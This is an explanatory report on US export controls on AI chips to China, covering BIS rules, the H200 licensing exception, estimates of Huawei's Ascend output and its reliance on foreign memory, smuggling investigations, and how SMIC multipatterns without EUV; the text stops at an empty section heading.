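# How Chinese progress in chipmaking, memory and packaging could weaken US export controls

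## What do US chip export controls restrict, and what lead do they protect?

US chip export controls are licensing rules that limit the advanced chips, chip components, chipmaking machines and manufacturing services that companies may supply to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers them. BIS issued the first broad set in October 2022, tightened it in 2023 and 2024, relaxed one part in January 2026 and closed a large gap in November 2026. The Netherlands and Japan, home to several indispensable makers of chipmaking machines, have similar rules.

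The controls matter because advanced AI takes a great deal of computing. Training creates a model, inference runs it to answer requests, and both can occupy thousands of specialised chips at a time. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the US law firm Morrison Foerster, says the series of controls is meant to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power that frontier models need, for both military and civilian uses. When BIS announced its December 2024 rules, it said they were also meant to impair China's ability to produce advanced chips itself. Progress inside Chinese factories affects that aim most directly.

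### The parts of an AI chip

"Chip" can mean a die, which is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, or the finished device, which usually holds several dies. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, logic dies in the finished device do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them hold data and feed it to the logic. Both sit on an interposer, usually a passive piece of silicon with dense copper wiring, and the package holds everything together as one component.

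Nvidia and Huawei design logic dies but rely on foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs. The largest foundry company is TSMC in Taiwan, and China's leading one is SMIC. A foundry deposits thin films on a silicon wafer, projects a pattern onto the wafer with light (lithography), etches the pattern into the material, and repeats the cycle for dozens of layers. Older lithography machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The newest use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres, which prints finer patterns in fewer steps.

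Engineers call each generation of manufacturing a process node and name it in nanometres, as in "7 nm" or "5 nm". The name indicates transistor density and performance, and a 7 nm chip need not have any part that measures 7 nanometres. Transistor density is a better guide to a process than its name. Epoch AI estimates the density of the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips at about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, and that of SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million.

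Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. It falls steeply as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects land at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, a die of area A has none with a probability of about e^(−A×D). With D set at 0.2 for illustration, about 45% of 4-square-centimetre dies work, but only about 20% of 8-square-centimetre dies do. Epoch AI thinks yield is probably why Huawei went from two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each in the Ascend 910C, its leading AI chip of 2025, to two of about 400 square millimetres each in the Ascend 950 of 2026.

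HBM is made in different factories from the logic die. Memory makers produce dies of DRAM, a computer's working memory, then stack them vertically and wire them together. The stack fits a lot of capacity into a small area, and its very wide connection to the logic die gives it high memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can move in and out each second. Without enough bandwidth, the arithmetic units sit idle until data arrives. Successive generations include HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4.

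Advanced packaging then joins logic and memory closely enough that they work as one chip. It also lets manufacturers combine several logic dies, since a single die can be no larger than about 850 square millimetres. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, combines two large logic dies with eight HBM stacks. Packaging has its own yield, and failures are expensive because they can waste working dies and memory.

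### What each layer of control covers

BIS's "foreign direct product" rules apply US export controls to items made in foreign factories if specified American technology, software or equipment was used to make them. The rules can therefore bind a foundry in Taiwan or a memory maker in South Korea. When a licence is needed, the chance of approval depends heavily on whether BIS reviews the application under a "presumption of denial", which means it starts from refusal, or case by case, without that presumption.

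The first rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), most visibly targeted finished chips, and it also covers computers that contain them. BIS grades chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, first shipped in 2022, performs roughly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The 2022 threshold was 4,800, but the rule restricted only chips that also had fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions for China with slower links but most of the original computing speed. In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed test and added a test of performance per unit of die area. Ordinary Chinese buyers can still legally buy weaker processors, including most consumer ones.

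BIS introduced controls on chipmaking tools at the same time as those on chips. The tool controls took effect on 7 October 2022, limits on Americans' support for certain Chinese chip factories on 12 October, and the chip controls on 21 October. The next large expansion came in December 2024, when BIS added 24 types of manufacturing equipment and three types of software tool. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions on Semiconductors and Advanced Computing* (2024) counts this as the third round of controls and describes its main target as China's effort to build an "independent and controllable" chip industry. The new rules also extended US jurisdiction to more foreign-made equipment, but exempted countries with comparable controls, including the Netherlands and Japan.

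Dutch and Japanese controls matter because American firms do not make every essential chipmaking machine. The Dutch company ASML alone makes EUV lithography machines, and the Dutch government has not allowed it to ship one to China. Since September 2023 the Netherlands has also required licences for ASML's more capable DUV machines, and a year later it took over licensing of two older models that Washington had already restricted. Japan, whose firms make lithography, etching, coating and cleaning equipment, has required licences for 23 types of tool since July 2023. China can still buy much of the equipment for older generations of chip, and its factories still use the DUV machines they bought before the rules took effect.

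The US controls foundry services separately, because a ban on finished chips would achieve little if a Chinese company could design an equivalent and order it from TSMC. Since January 2025, BIS has presumed that a logic chip made on a 16 nm-class or finer process is a controlled data-centre chip unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to rebut that presumption. According to Morrison Foerster, it affects both foundries and packaging firms when they handle chips from designers without "approved" or "authorized" status, and the remaining ways to rebut the presumption depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Chinese designers can still order chips made on older processes.

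BIS first controlled HBM as a separate product in December 2024. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists memory among the subjects of eight new and eight revised entries on the US control list. The threshold is a bandwidth of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, according to WorldECR (2024), which also notes a licence exception for certain US and allied facilities. Ordinary phone and laptop memory falls below this threshold.

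The remaining layer of controls applies to companies instead of products. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive items under US jurisdiction, including many items that other Chinese firms can buy without one. Huawei has been on the list since 2019 and SMIC since 2020, and BIS added 140 entries in December 2024, including Chinese toolmakers. A subsidiary with a different name can fall outside its parent's listing. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, then suspended it that November for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027. During the suspension, unlisted affiliates face the controls that apply to China as a whole, but not automatically those on their parent.

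### The H200 exception and the position in December 2026

The largest relaxation concerns the H200, an Nvidia chip with about the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 and more memory. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow its sale to China, and BIS announced the revised policy on 13 January in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The legal text, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits, but Nvidia's newer B300 exceeds them, with a TPP of about 54,000 and bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second according to Epoch AI.

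The written conditions are strict. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and exports may not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from them. An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries and for Chinese companies' facilities abroad.

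In practice, Beijing has been at least as large an obstacle as Washington. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first limited deliveries to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import approvals from the Chinese government. Each company's US allowance was reportedly as high as 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. By November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers and several large internet firms had received about 10,000 chips each, but around 600,000 chips were in Hong Kong without Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips had already cleared US export controls.

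Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and, according to AsiaOne, did not say whether the halt was permanent. BIS did not list the H200 policy among the changes it made that month, so licences still appear to be available.

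Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also legally use chips they could not import by renting them in another country. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, now requires exporters to have a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or roughly 750 H100s. Smaller rentals remain legal without a licence, as does computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show on a shopping site.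 Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions. *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third countries* (Gonzalez, 3 December 2026) covers this effort to prevent diversion to China. BIS also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan for worldwide chip licensing that it had never enforced. As of December 2026, the controls are therefore looser than in 2024 for one class of older Nvidia chip, but tighter for rented computing, chip designers and third countries.

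### The lead as usable computing power

These controls protect a lead in the total amount of computing that each side can put to work. Three factors determine it:

usable computing power = number of chips × performance per chip × share of that performance achieved in practice

Each layer of US export controls affects the number of chips China has, the performance of each chip, or how long its logic sits idle, and some layers affect more than one of these. Controls on chipmaking tools keep Chinese factories on older process nodes, which lowers performance per chip, and can also reduce the number of good dies a factory produces. A shortage of HBM limits how many chips a company can finish, or forces it to use slower memory that leaves the logic idle for longer. The H200 policy limits performance per chip through its ceilings and the number of chips through its 50% cap. BIS justifies the policy's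 conditions partly as a way to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding the "capabilities or supply capacity" of the United States, a goal that concerns total computing capacity.

Moderate gaps in the number of chips and in the speed of each chip multiply into a very large gap in total computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, about four times as many. In H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the peak arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, about 26 times as much. The average Huawei chip thus counts as about 0.6 of an H100 and the average Nvidia chip as about 3.9. These estimates cover one year's production by two companies, not everything that China or the United States has installed.

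They also leave out the third factor, which is how much of their peak speed chips reach in practice. No chip runs at its peak all the time, because it waits for memory, for other chips and for software that schedules the work poorly. Epoch AI judges that Huawei's software, CANN, is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA and that the real gap is probably wider as a result. As a hypothetical example, if Nvidia's chips achieved 40% of their peak and Huawei's 30%, the ratio would rise from 26 to about 35. Better software or faster connections between chips could narrow the gap without any improvement in the factories.

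A benchmark lead is the gap, in points or months, between the best US and best Chinese models on standard tests. It does not directly measure a lead in computing power, because scores also depend on training methods, data and researchers' skill, and a laboratory can concentrate scarce chips on a single strong model. Scores also do not measure how many people a country can serve with that model or how many experiments its researchers can run at once. Two countries could therefore have models with nearly equal scores even if one had many times more computing power to run and improve its models.

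## How much AI computing power does China have, and how much rests on foreign parts?

China's AI computing power comes from chips that Chinese companies design, from Nvidia chips inside the country and from chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Huawei's Ascend line is the largest domestic source. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 is a median estimate, up from 800,000 in 2025. Its figure for Nvidia is 5.9 million chips, up from 4.5 million. The 26-fold gap in computing power is the product of two smaller gaps:

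gap in computing power = gap in units × gap per chip ≈ 3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26

Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million, a gap that Epoch AI rounds to a factor of 25. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's total reaches only 6% of Nvidia's. The gap per chip is the ratio between the average peak arithmetic speeds of the two companies' chips.

Epoch AI bases the Huawei figure on memory supply, because memory limits Huawei's production most. It estimates how much memory of each type Huawei can obtain, assigns each type to the Ascend model it fits, and calculates how many finished chips the memory can support. It derives Nvidia's output in a similar way from the company's share of the world's HBM. It converts chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds on 8-bit numbers, or on 16-bit numbers for the Ascend 910C, which does not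 handle 8-bit numbers natively.

Epoch AI's total for Huawei matches a Wall Street Journal report that the company expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. The match adds less support than a fully independent estimate would, because half of Epoch AI's total comes from another press report about Huawei's plans. Both numbers could be too high if Huawei misses its targets.

### The Ascend 950 beside Nvidia's chips

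Huawei's main chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same logic dies but different memory, each suited to a different stage of inference. In the first stage, prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte read from memory. In the second, decode, it generates the answer piece by piece and rereads the model's parameters for each piece, so memory bandwidth usually limits its speed.

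Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and was mass-producing it in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI thinks the chip's memory is close to LPDDR, which is cheaper and slower than HBM. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules are too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The 950DT, which Huawei scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, has faster memory and is better suited to decode.

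| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance (TPP) | 8,000 | 8,000 | about 16,000 | about 54,000 |
| Peak 4-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 2,000 | 2,000 | no native support | 13,500 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 1.6 | 4 | similar to the 950DT | 8 |
| Memory capacity of the Ascends (gigabytes) | 128 | 144 or 96 | | |
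| Approximate price | | $20,000 (assumed) | | $40,000 |

The 950DT therefore has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100 and similar memory bandwidth. The B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950DT at 4-bit arithmetic but has only twice the bandwidth. Per dollar, the B300 offers about 3.4 times the 4-bit arithmetic speed and the same bandwidth.

The price comparisons are the least certain, because the $20,000 price for the 950DT is Epoch AI's assumption. If the 950DT cost $30,000, the B300 would offer about five times as much arithmetic per dollar and 50% more bandwidth per dollar. Price also matters less than usual because Huawei's memory supply limits how many 950DTs Chinese companies can buy, however much they are willing to spend.

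Peak arithmetic speed is the better guide to a chip's performance in training and prefill, while memory bandwidth is the better guide for much of decode. A Chinese company that mainly serves existing models could therefore be less far behind than one that trains new ones. The 950PR is an exception because its memory bandwidth is only a fifth of the B300's and half that of Huawei's 910C.

### What the 1.5 million chips are made from

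Only about one in six Ascends in the 2026 estimate uses Chinese-made HBM. The table gives Epoch AI's unit estimates and an approximate conversion into computing power, which counts each Ascend 950 as about 0.5 of an H100 and each 910C as about 0.8, the value that Epoch AI's total implies.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
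| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

About a third of the chips use foreign HBM, but they provide about 43% of the computing power because the older 910C has a higher peak speed than the 950.

Most of the foreign HBM reached China just before the US controls on it took effect. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the total at 13 million stacks, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million. Samsung shipped 7 million of those between 2 December 2024, when the US announced the controls, and the compliance deadline on 31 December.

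Epoch AI uses the same 13 million stacks to estimate how much HBM Huawei had left at the start of 2026. At 16 gigabytes each, the stacks hold 208 million gigabytes, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of this, or about 166 million. By the end of 2025 Huawei had made roughly 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, the model before the 910C, with 64 gigabytes each, and 610,000 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each. If one package in five failed, those chips used about 122 million gigabytes. The remaining 45 million are enough for 280,000 working 910Cs. HBM smuggled in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000, which brings the total to 430,000.

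The remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is sensitive to the assumptions. If Huawei received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, the stockpile would support about 150,000 chips instead of 280,000. The smuggling figures are even less reliable, as Epoch AI infers them from the revenue of two distributors and calls them "highly speculative".

#### Logic dies from TSMC

Huawei has also relied on foreign logic dies. According to Patel and colleagues, it obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls, and used them while SMIC was still expanding its production. A 910B contains one of these dies, and a 910C contains two. Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 needed about 2 million dies, not counting dies lost in packaging, so the TSMC dies could in principle have supplied almost all of that output.

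Analysts disagree about how much SMIC contributed in those years. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, says SMIC may have made few or none of the dies for these two models. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, he notes that the Ascend 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C on Huawei's roadmap, which may be a sign that Chinese factories were struggling. A teardown cited by Epoch AI did find TSMC logic in the 910C, along with HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Patel and colleagues, by contrast, thought SMIC was already making plenty of dies. They expected it to produce enough in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, more than Huawei had the memory to finish.

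The disagreement matters less for 2026. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about the middle of the year, and Epoch AI expects the Ascend 950 to rely much more on SMIC. China therefore now depends more on foreign memory than on foreign logic dies, although SMIC's own factories still use foreign machines.

#### What remains without foreign memory

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. The 430,000 Ascend 910Cs are therefore mostly a one-off, and Huawei will have to replace them with chips that use new memory, whether Chinese or smuggled.

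Without any foreign HBM, Huawei's 2026 output would fall to about 990,000 chips, or 500,000 H100-equivalents, about 2% of Nvidia's output. The figure includes the 950PR, on the assumption that its memory is Chinese. Counting only the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM gives about 120,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's output is nearly 200 times as large. Epoch AI uses this narrower measure when it says that Huawei's output on Chinese HBM alone could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The measure shows how little of the most useful memory China makes, but it understates what Huawei can build without foreign memory.

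The supply of Chinese HBM is small in 2026 because its makers have only just begun to expand. CXMT, China's largest memory company, made very little at the start of the year, and XMC is smaller. Epoch AI assumes that five months pass between the start of work on a memory wafer and a finished Ascend, so much of the capacity that CXMT adds in 2026 will not produce chips until 2027. It also treats forecasts of CXMT's capacity as the level at the end of each year, not the average. Together, these two assumptions reduce the 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM by a factor of four, to 240,000. If both are too cautious, the number could be closer to a million.

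Huawei's total output compares somewhat better with Nvidia's in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic speed, though the gap is still very large. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's total bandwidth is 71 times that of the Ascend chips with Chinese HBM. Including the other Ascends, at each model's bandwidth, lowers the ratio to about 18, compared with 26 for arithmetic speed.

### Why other estimates differ

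| Estimate | Ascends in 2025 | Ascends in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 with Chinese HBM | |
| McGuire, median case, December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million | about 2% |
| McGuire, high case, December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million | about 4% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | under 4% |

Patel and colleagues agreed with Epoch AI about production in 2025 but expected it to fall steeply in 2026. They thought that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, and that Huawei could not reach even a million chips without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is almost the same, but its calculation also includes some foreign HBM for 2026, which Patel and colleagues expected to run out by the end of 2025. Patel and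 colleagues also dismissed slower memory such as LPDDR as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference, but Huawei then built the 950PR around memory of roughly that kind.

Chips with that design make up half of the units in Epoch AI's estimate. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were no obstacle. They were probably right that HBM would be the bottleneck, but they underestimated how far Huawei would go to work around it. However, a chip designed for prefill cannot replace a 910C in every task.

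McGuire's median case starts from the top of the published range for 2025, which he gives as 200,000 to 400,000 chips, and assumes growth from there without modelling the supply of parts. His high case doubles every figure, which makes 800,000 chips for 2025. He gives SemiAnalysis's estimate for that year as 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, well below the 805,000 that Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis published in September 2025. The 800,000 he presented as an aggressive assumption is therefore close to what both SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI consider the actual number.

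McGuire's conclusion still holds after the correction. He wrote to oppose the sale of H200s to China, and he made his high case generous to Huawei so that the argument would work even if Huawei did well. Epoch AI puts Huawei's computing power at nearly the same share of Nvidia's, despite counting fewer Ascends, because it also expects fewer Nvidia chips (5.9 million, against McGuire's 6.75 million). The number of Ascends is uncertain by a factor of two or more, but Huawei's computing power is far below Nvidia's in all of these estimates.

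All of these estimates rely on peak speeds. According to McGuire, researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that the 910C achieved about 60% of the H100's performance, although it has about 80% of the H100's total processing performance (TPP). If the other Ascend chips fell short by as much, Nvidia's lead in 2026 would be about 35-fold instead of 26-fold.

Annual production also differs from the total China has installed. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs. If a 910B is half as fast as a 910C, Huawei's production from 2024 to 2026 adds up to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, slightly less than Nvidia makes in an average month of 2026.

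### Other Chinese chip designers

Like Huawei, the Chinese companies Cambricon and Moore Threads design and sell AI chips. Epoch AI says that Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba (through its chip unit, T-Head) are all increasing production. Patel and colleagues describe Cambricon's chip as popular among Chinese companies, especially ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

There are many of these companies, but they add relatively little computing power. According to McGuire, Cambricon hoped to sell 300,000 chips in 2026. Its best chip, the Siyuan 590, has about 80% of the performance of Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. He calculates that 300,000 of them would provide roughly 75,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, or 12% as much as 800,000 Ascend 910Cs.

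Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI computing production. Other Chinese designers would then add about 220,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, bringing the Chinese total to roughly 1.1 million. They also compete with Huawei for parts. Epoch AI assumes that they will get a quarter of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and a growing share after that, so making more Cambricon or T-Head chips with Chinese HBM may mean making fewer Huawei Ascends.

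Counting every chip designer, not only Huawei and Nvidia, would not narrow the gap between China and the United States, because Nvidia also has large American rivals. McGuire estimates that Google's own AI chips in 2025 had about 34% as much computing power as all of Nvidia's. Nvidia therefore probably accounts for a smaller share of American production than Huawei does of Chinese production.

### Nvidia chips by licence, rental and diversion

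Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia hardware when they can get it, according to Epoch AI. Before the H200, the best Nvidia chip they could legally import was the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power. Legal H200 imports could therefore increase China's computing power quickly. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise produce in any single year until 2028 or 2029. President Trump's terms limited sales to approved customers. MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China* reports that they also gave the United States 25% of the profits.

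Actual deliveries have been far smaller. Several large internet firms had each received about 10,000 H200s by November 2026, which suggests that the mainland had tens of thousands. The roughly 600,000 in Hong Kong matter much more. At about one H100-equivalent each, they equal about two-thirds of the computing power of everything Huawei will make in 2026. If Beijing let them in, they would add more computing power than Huawei could add in several years of making Ascends with Chinese HBM at the 2026 rate.

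Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has played down China's need for such imports. He also said, in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*, that the company's forecast included nothing from China, even though Washington had approved some licences. He has long had a commercial interest in looser controls. The amounts Chinese companies have agreed to pay for computing power abroad suggest they want far more than they have.

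#### Computing power rented abroad

No one has published a reliable total for the chips that Chinese companies rented abroad before the rule of November 2026, but leaked records from Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, give an idea of the scale. *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) describes 110 entries from 2024 and 2025 worth about $13.3 billion. That sum includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, so it does not measure sales.

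Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, appears repeatedly as a customer. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, under an agreement that runs to March 2028. That is nearly $3.5 million per module or system, which suggests that each is a rack of 72 chips. If so, the entries cover between 44,000 and 76,000 chips, depending on how much they overlap. At the B300's speed, those chips would equal roughly 150,000 to 260,000 H100s, or between a sixth and almost a third of Huawei's production in 2026.

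Those numbers are what the companies planned, and the real amount could be much lower. Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead, who ultimately used all the equipment or whether the companies had any export licences they needed. Renting computing power abroad was also different from moving the chips into China, which required a licence under US law.

#### Diverted chips and the Megaspeed affair

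Criminal cases show only the part of chip smuggling to China that investigators have found. The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) counts 17 defendants in six investigations since President Trump returned to office, over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 servers, which would hold about 7,300 chips at the usual eight per server.

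The largest recent smuggling case concerns servers worth $2.5 billion, according to *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026). Megaspeed's records list H100 servers at about $245,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 10,000 servers with some 80,000 chips, or roughly a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output. This is only an indication of scale, because newer servers cost more and contain faster chips.

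Megaspeed became the centre of a political scandal in November 2026. Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, founded the company in 2023, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible export violations, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The Justice Department has since taken over a criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026, the US government added Megaspeed and six related firms, including the Alibaba subsidiary Apex, to the Entity List (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026).

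BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion, not a finding that diversion took place. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The most serious accusation came on 8 December 2026, when the U.S. Department of Justice announced an expanded indictment alleging that three people conspired to divert Nvidia servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Gooding, in *Jensen Huang Faces Two New Bombshells as Nvidia Scrutiny Grows*, quotes the US attorney as saying that some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military. Prosecutors have yet to prove any of these allegations in court.

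Other evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Bloomberg reported in November that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Indonesian police searched a Megaspeed subsidiary and found empty server racks but no AI chips (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*). The empty racks do not show whether the chips ever arrived or where they went.

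Jensen Huang told congressional investigators on 1 December that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Representative Gregory Meeks, who attended the closed interview, said that Huang conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports both statements. Meeks's account does not give the number of chips or show whether any came through Megaspeed.

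## How far can China's factories go without EUV lithography?

SMIC makes its most advanced chips entirely with DUV lithography because it cannot buy EUV machines. Even so, its newest process in mass production, N+3, fits slightly more transistors into a square millimetre than N6, an older TSMC process that uses some EUV. Reaching this density without EUV takes extra manufacturing steps, which slow production and ruin more dies. Both problems are worst for AI chips, because their dies are several times as large as those in phones.

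The wavelength of the light limits how closely a lithography machine can place lines. Engineers describe the spacing by its pitch, the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next. The smallest pitch that a single exposure can print is

pitch = 2 × k₁ × λ / NA

λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k₁ reflects how well the factory controls the process. In theory k₁ cannot fall below 0.25. The best DUV machines put water between the lens and the wafer to reach an NA of 1.35. With k₁ at 0.28, their 193 nm light can print a pitch of about 80 nm. At the same k₁, an EUV machine with an NA of 0.33 can print a pitch of about 23 nm, though factories use somewhat coarser pitches in practice. The finest metal lines on N+3 have a pitch of 32.5 nm, which is far too fine for one DUV exposure.

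### How multipatterning works

Multipatterning builds one fine layer out of several coarser steps. The simplest version exposes and etches half of the lines, then places the other half in the gaps between them. The spacing then depends on how accurately the second exposure lines up with the first. In self-aligned double patterning, the thickness of a film sets the spacing instead:

1. The lithography machine prints lines at a pitch of 80 nm, and the factory etches them into a temporary layer.
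2. A deposition tool coats the tops and sides of the lines with a thin, even film.
3. An etching tool cuts straight down, which removes the film from flat surfaces but leaves it on the sides of the lines.
4. The factory removes the original lines. Each one leaves two thin walls behind, so the pitch is now 40 nm.
5. The walls act as a stencil for etching the layer below.

Quadruple patterning repeats the coating and etching, using the walls in place of the original lines, which divides the starting pitch by four. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) examined N+3 for SemiAnalysis in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* and concluded that SMIC uses quadruple patterning for the finest metal layer and for the fins. The fins are thin ridges of silicon that carry current through each transistor, and their pitch appears to start at 128 nm and end at 32 nm. The next two metal layers, with pitches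 of 38 and 40 nm, need only double patterning.

These methods produce long parallel lines, but a circuit needs short, separate pieces. The factory therefore cuts the lines with further exposures, each of which needs its own mask (the plate that carries the pattern). A layer that EUV could print in one exposure can need one DUV exposure for the lines and two or three for the cuts, plus several rounds of coating and etching.

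Each exposure also has to line up with what is already on the wafer. The finest metal lines on N+3 are 21.5 to 24 nm wide, which leaves only about 10 nm between neighbours. If, for example, every exposure landed about 2.5 nm off target in a random direction, two exposures would typically be misaligned by 2.5 × √2, or about 3.5 nm. A connection that far off, about a third of the gap, may leak current into the wrong line.

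The extra steps also take up machine time. If a layer needs three exposures instead of one, each lithography machine can process only a third as many wafers for that layer, so the factory must buy more machines to maintain its output. Each extra step can also damage some of the dies. If each of 100 extra steps left 99.9% of the dies undamaged, only about 90% would survive them all.

A manufacturer that accepts slow production and low yield can use fairly old machines. According to Patel and colleagues, ASML's NXT:1980, an older DUV model, can make 7 nm-class logic and probably finer chips if someone subsidises the inefficiency.

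### From N+1 to N+3

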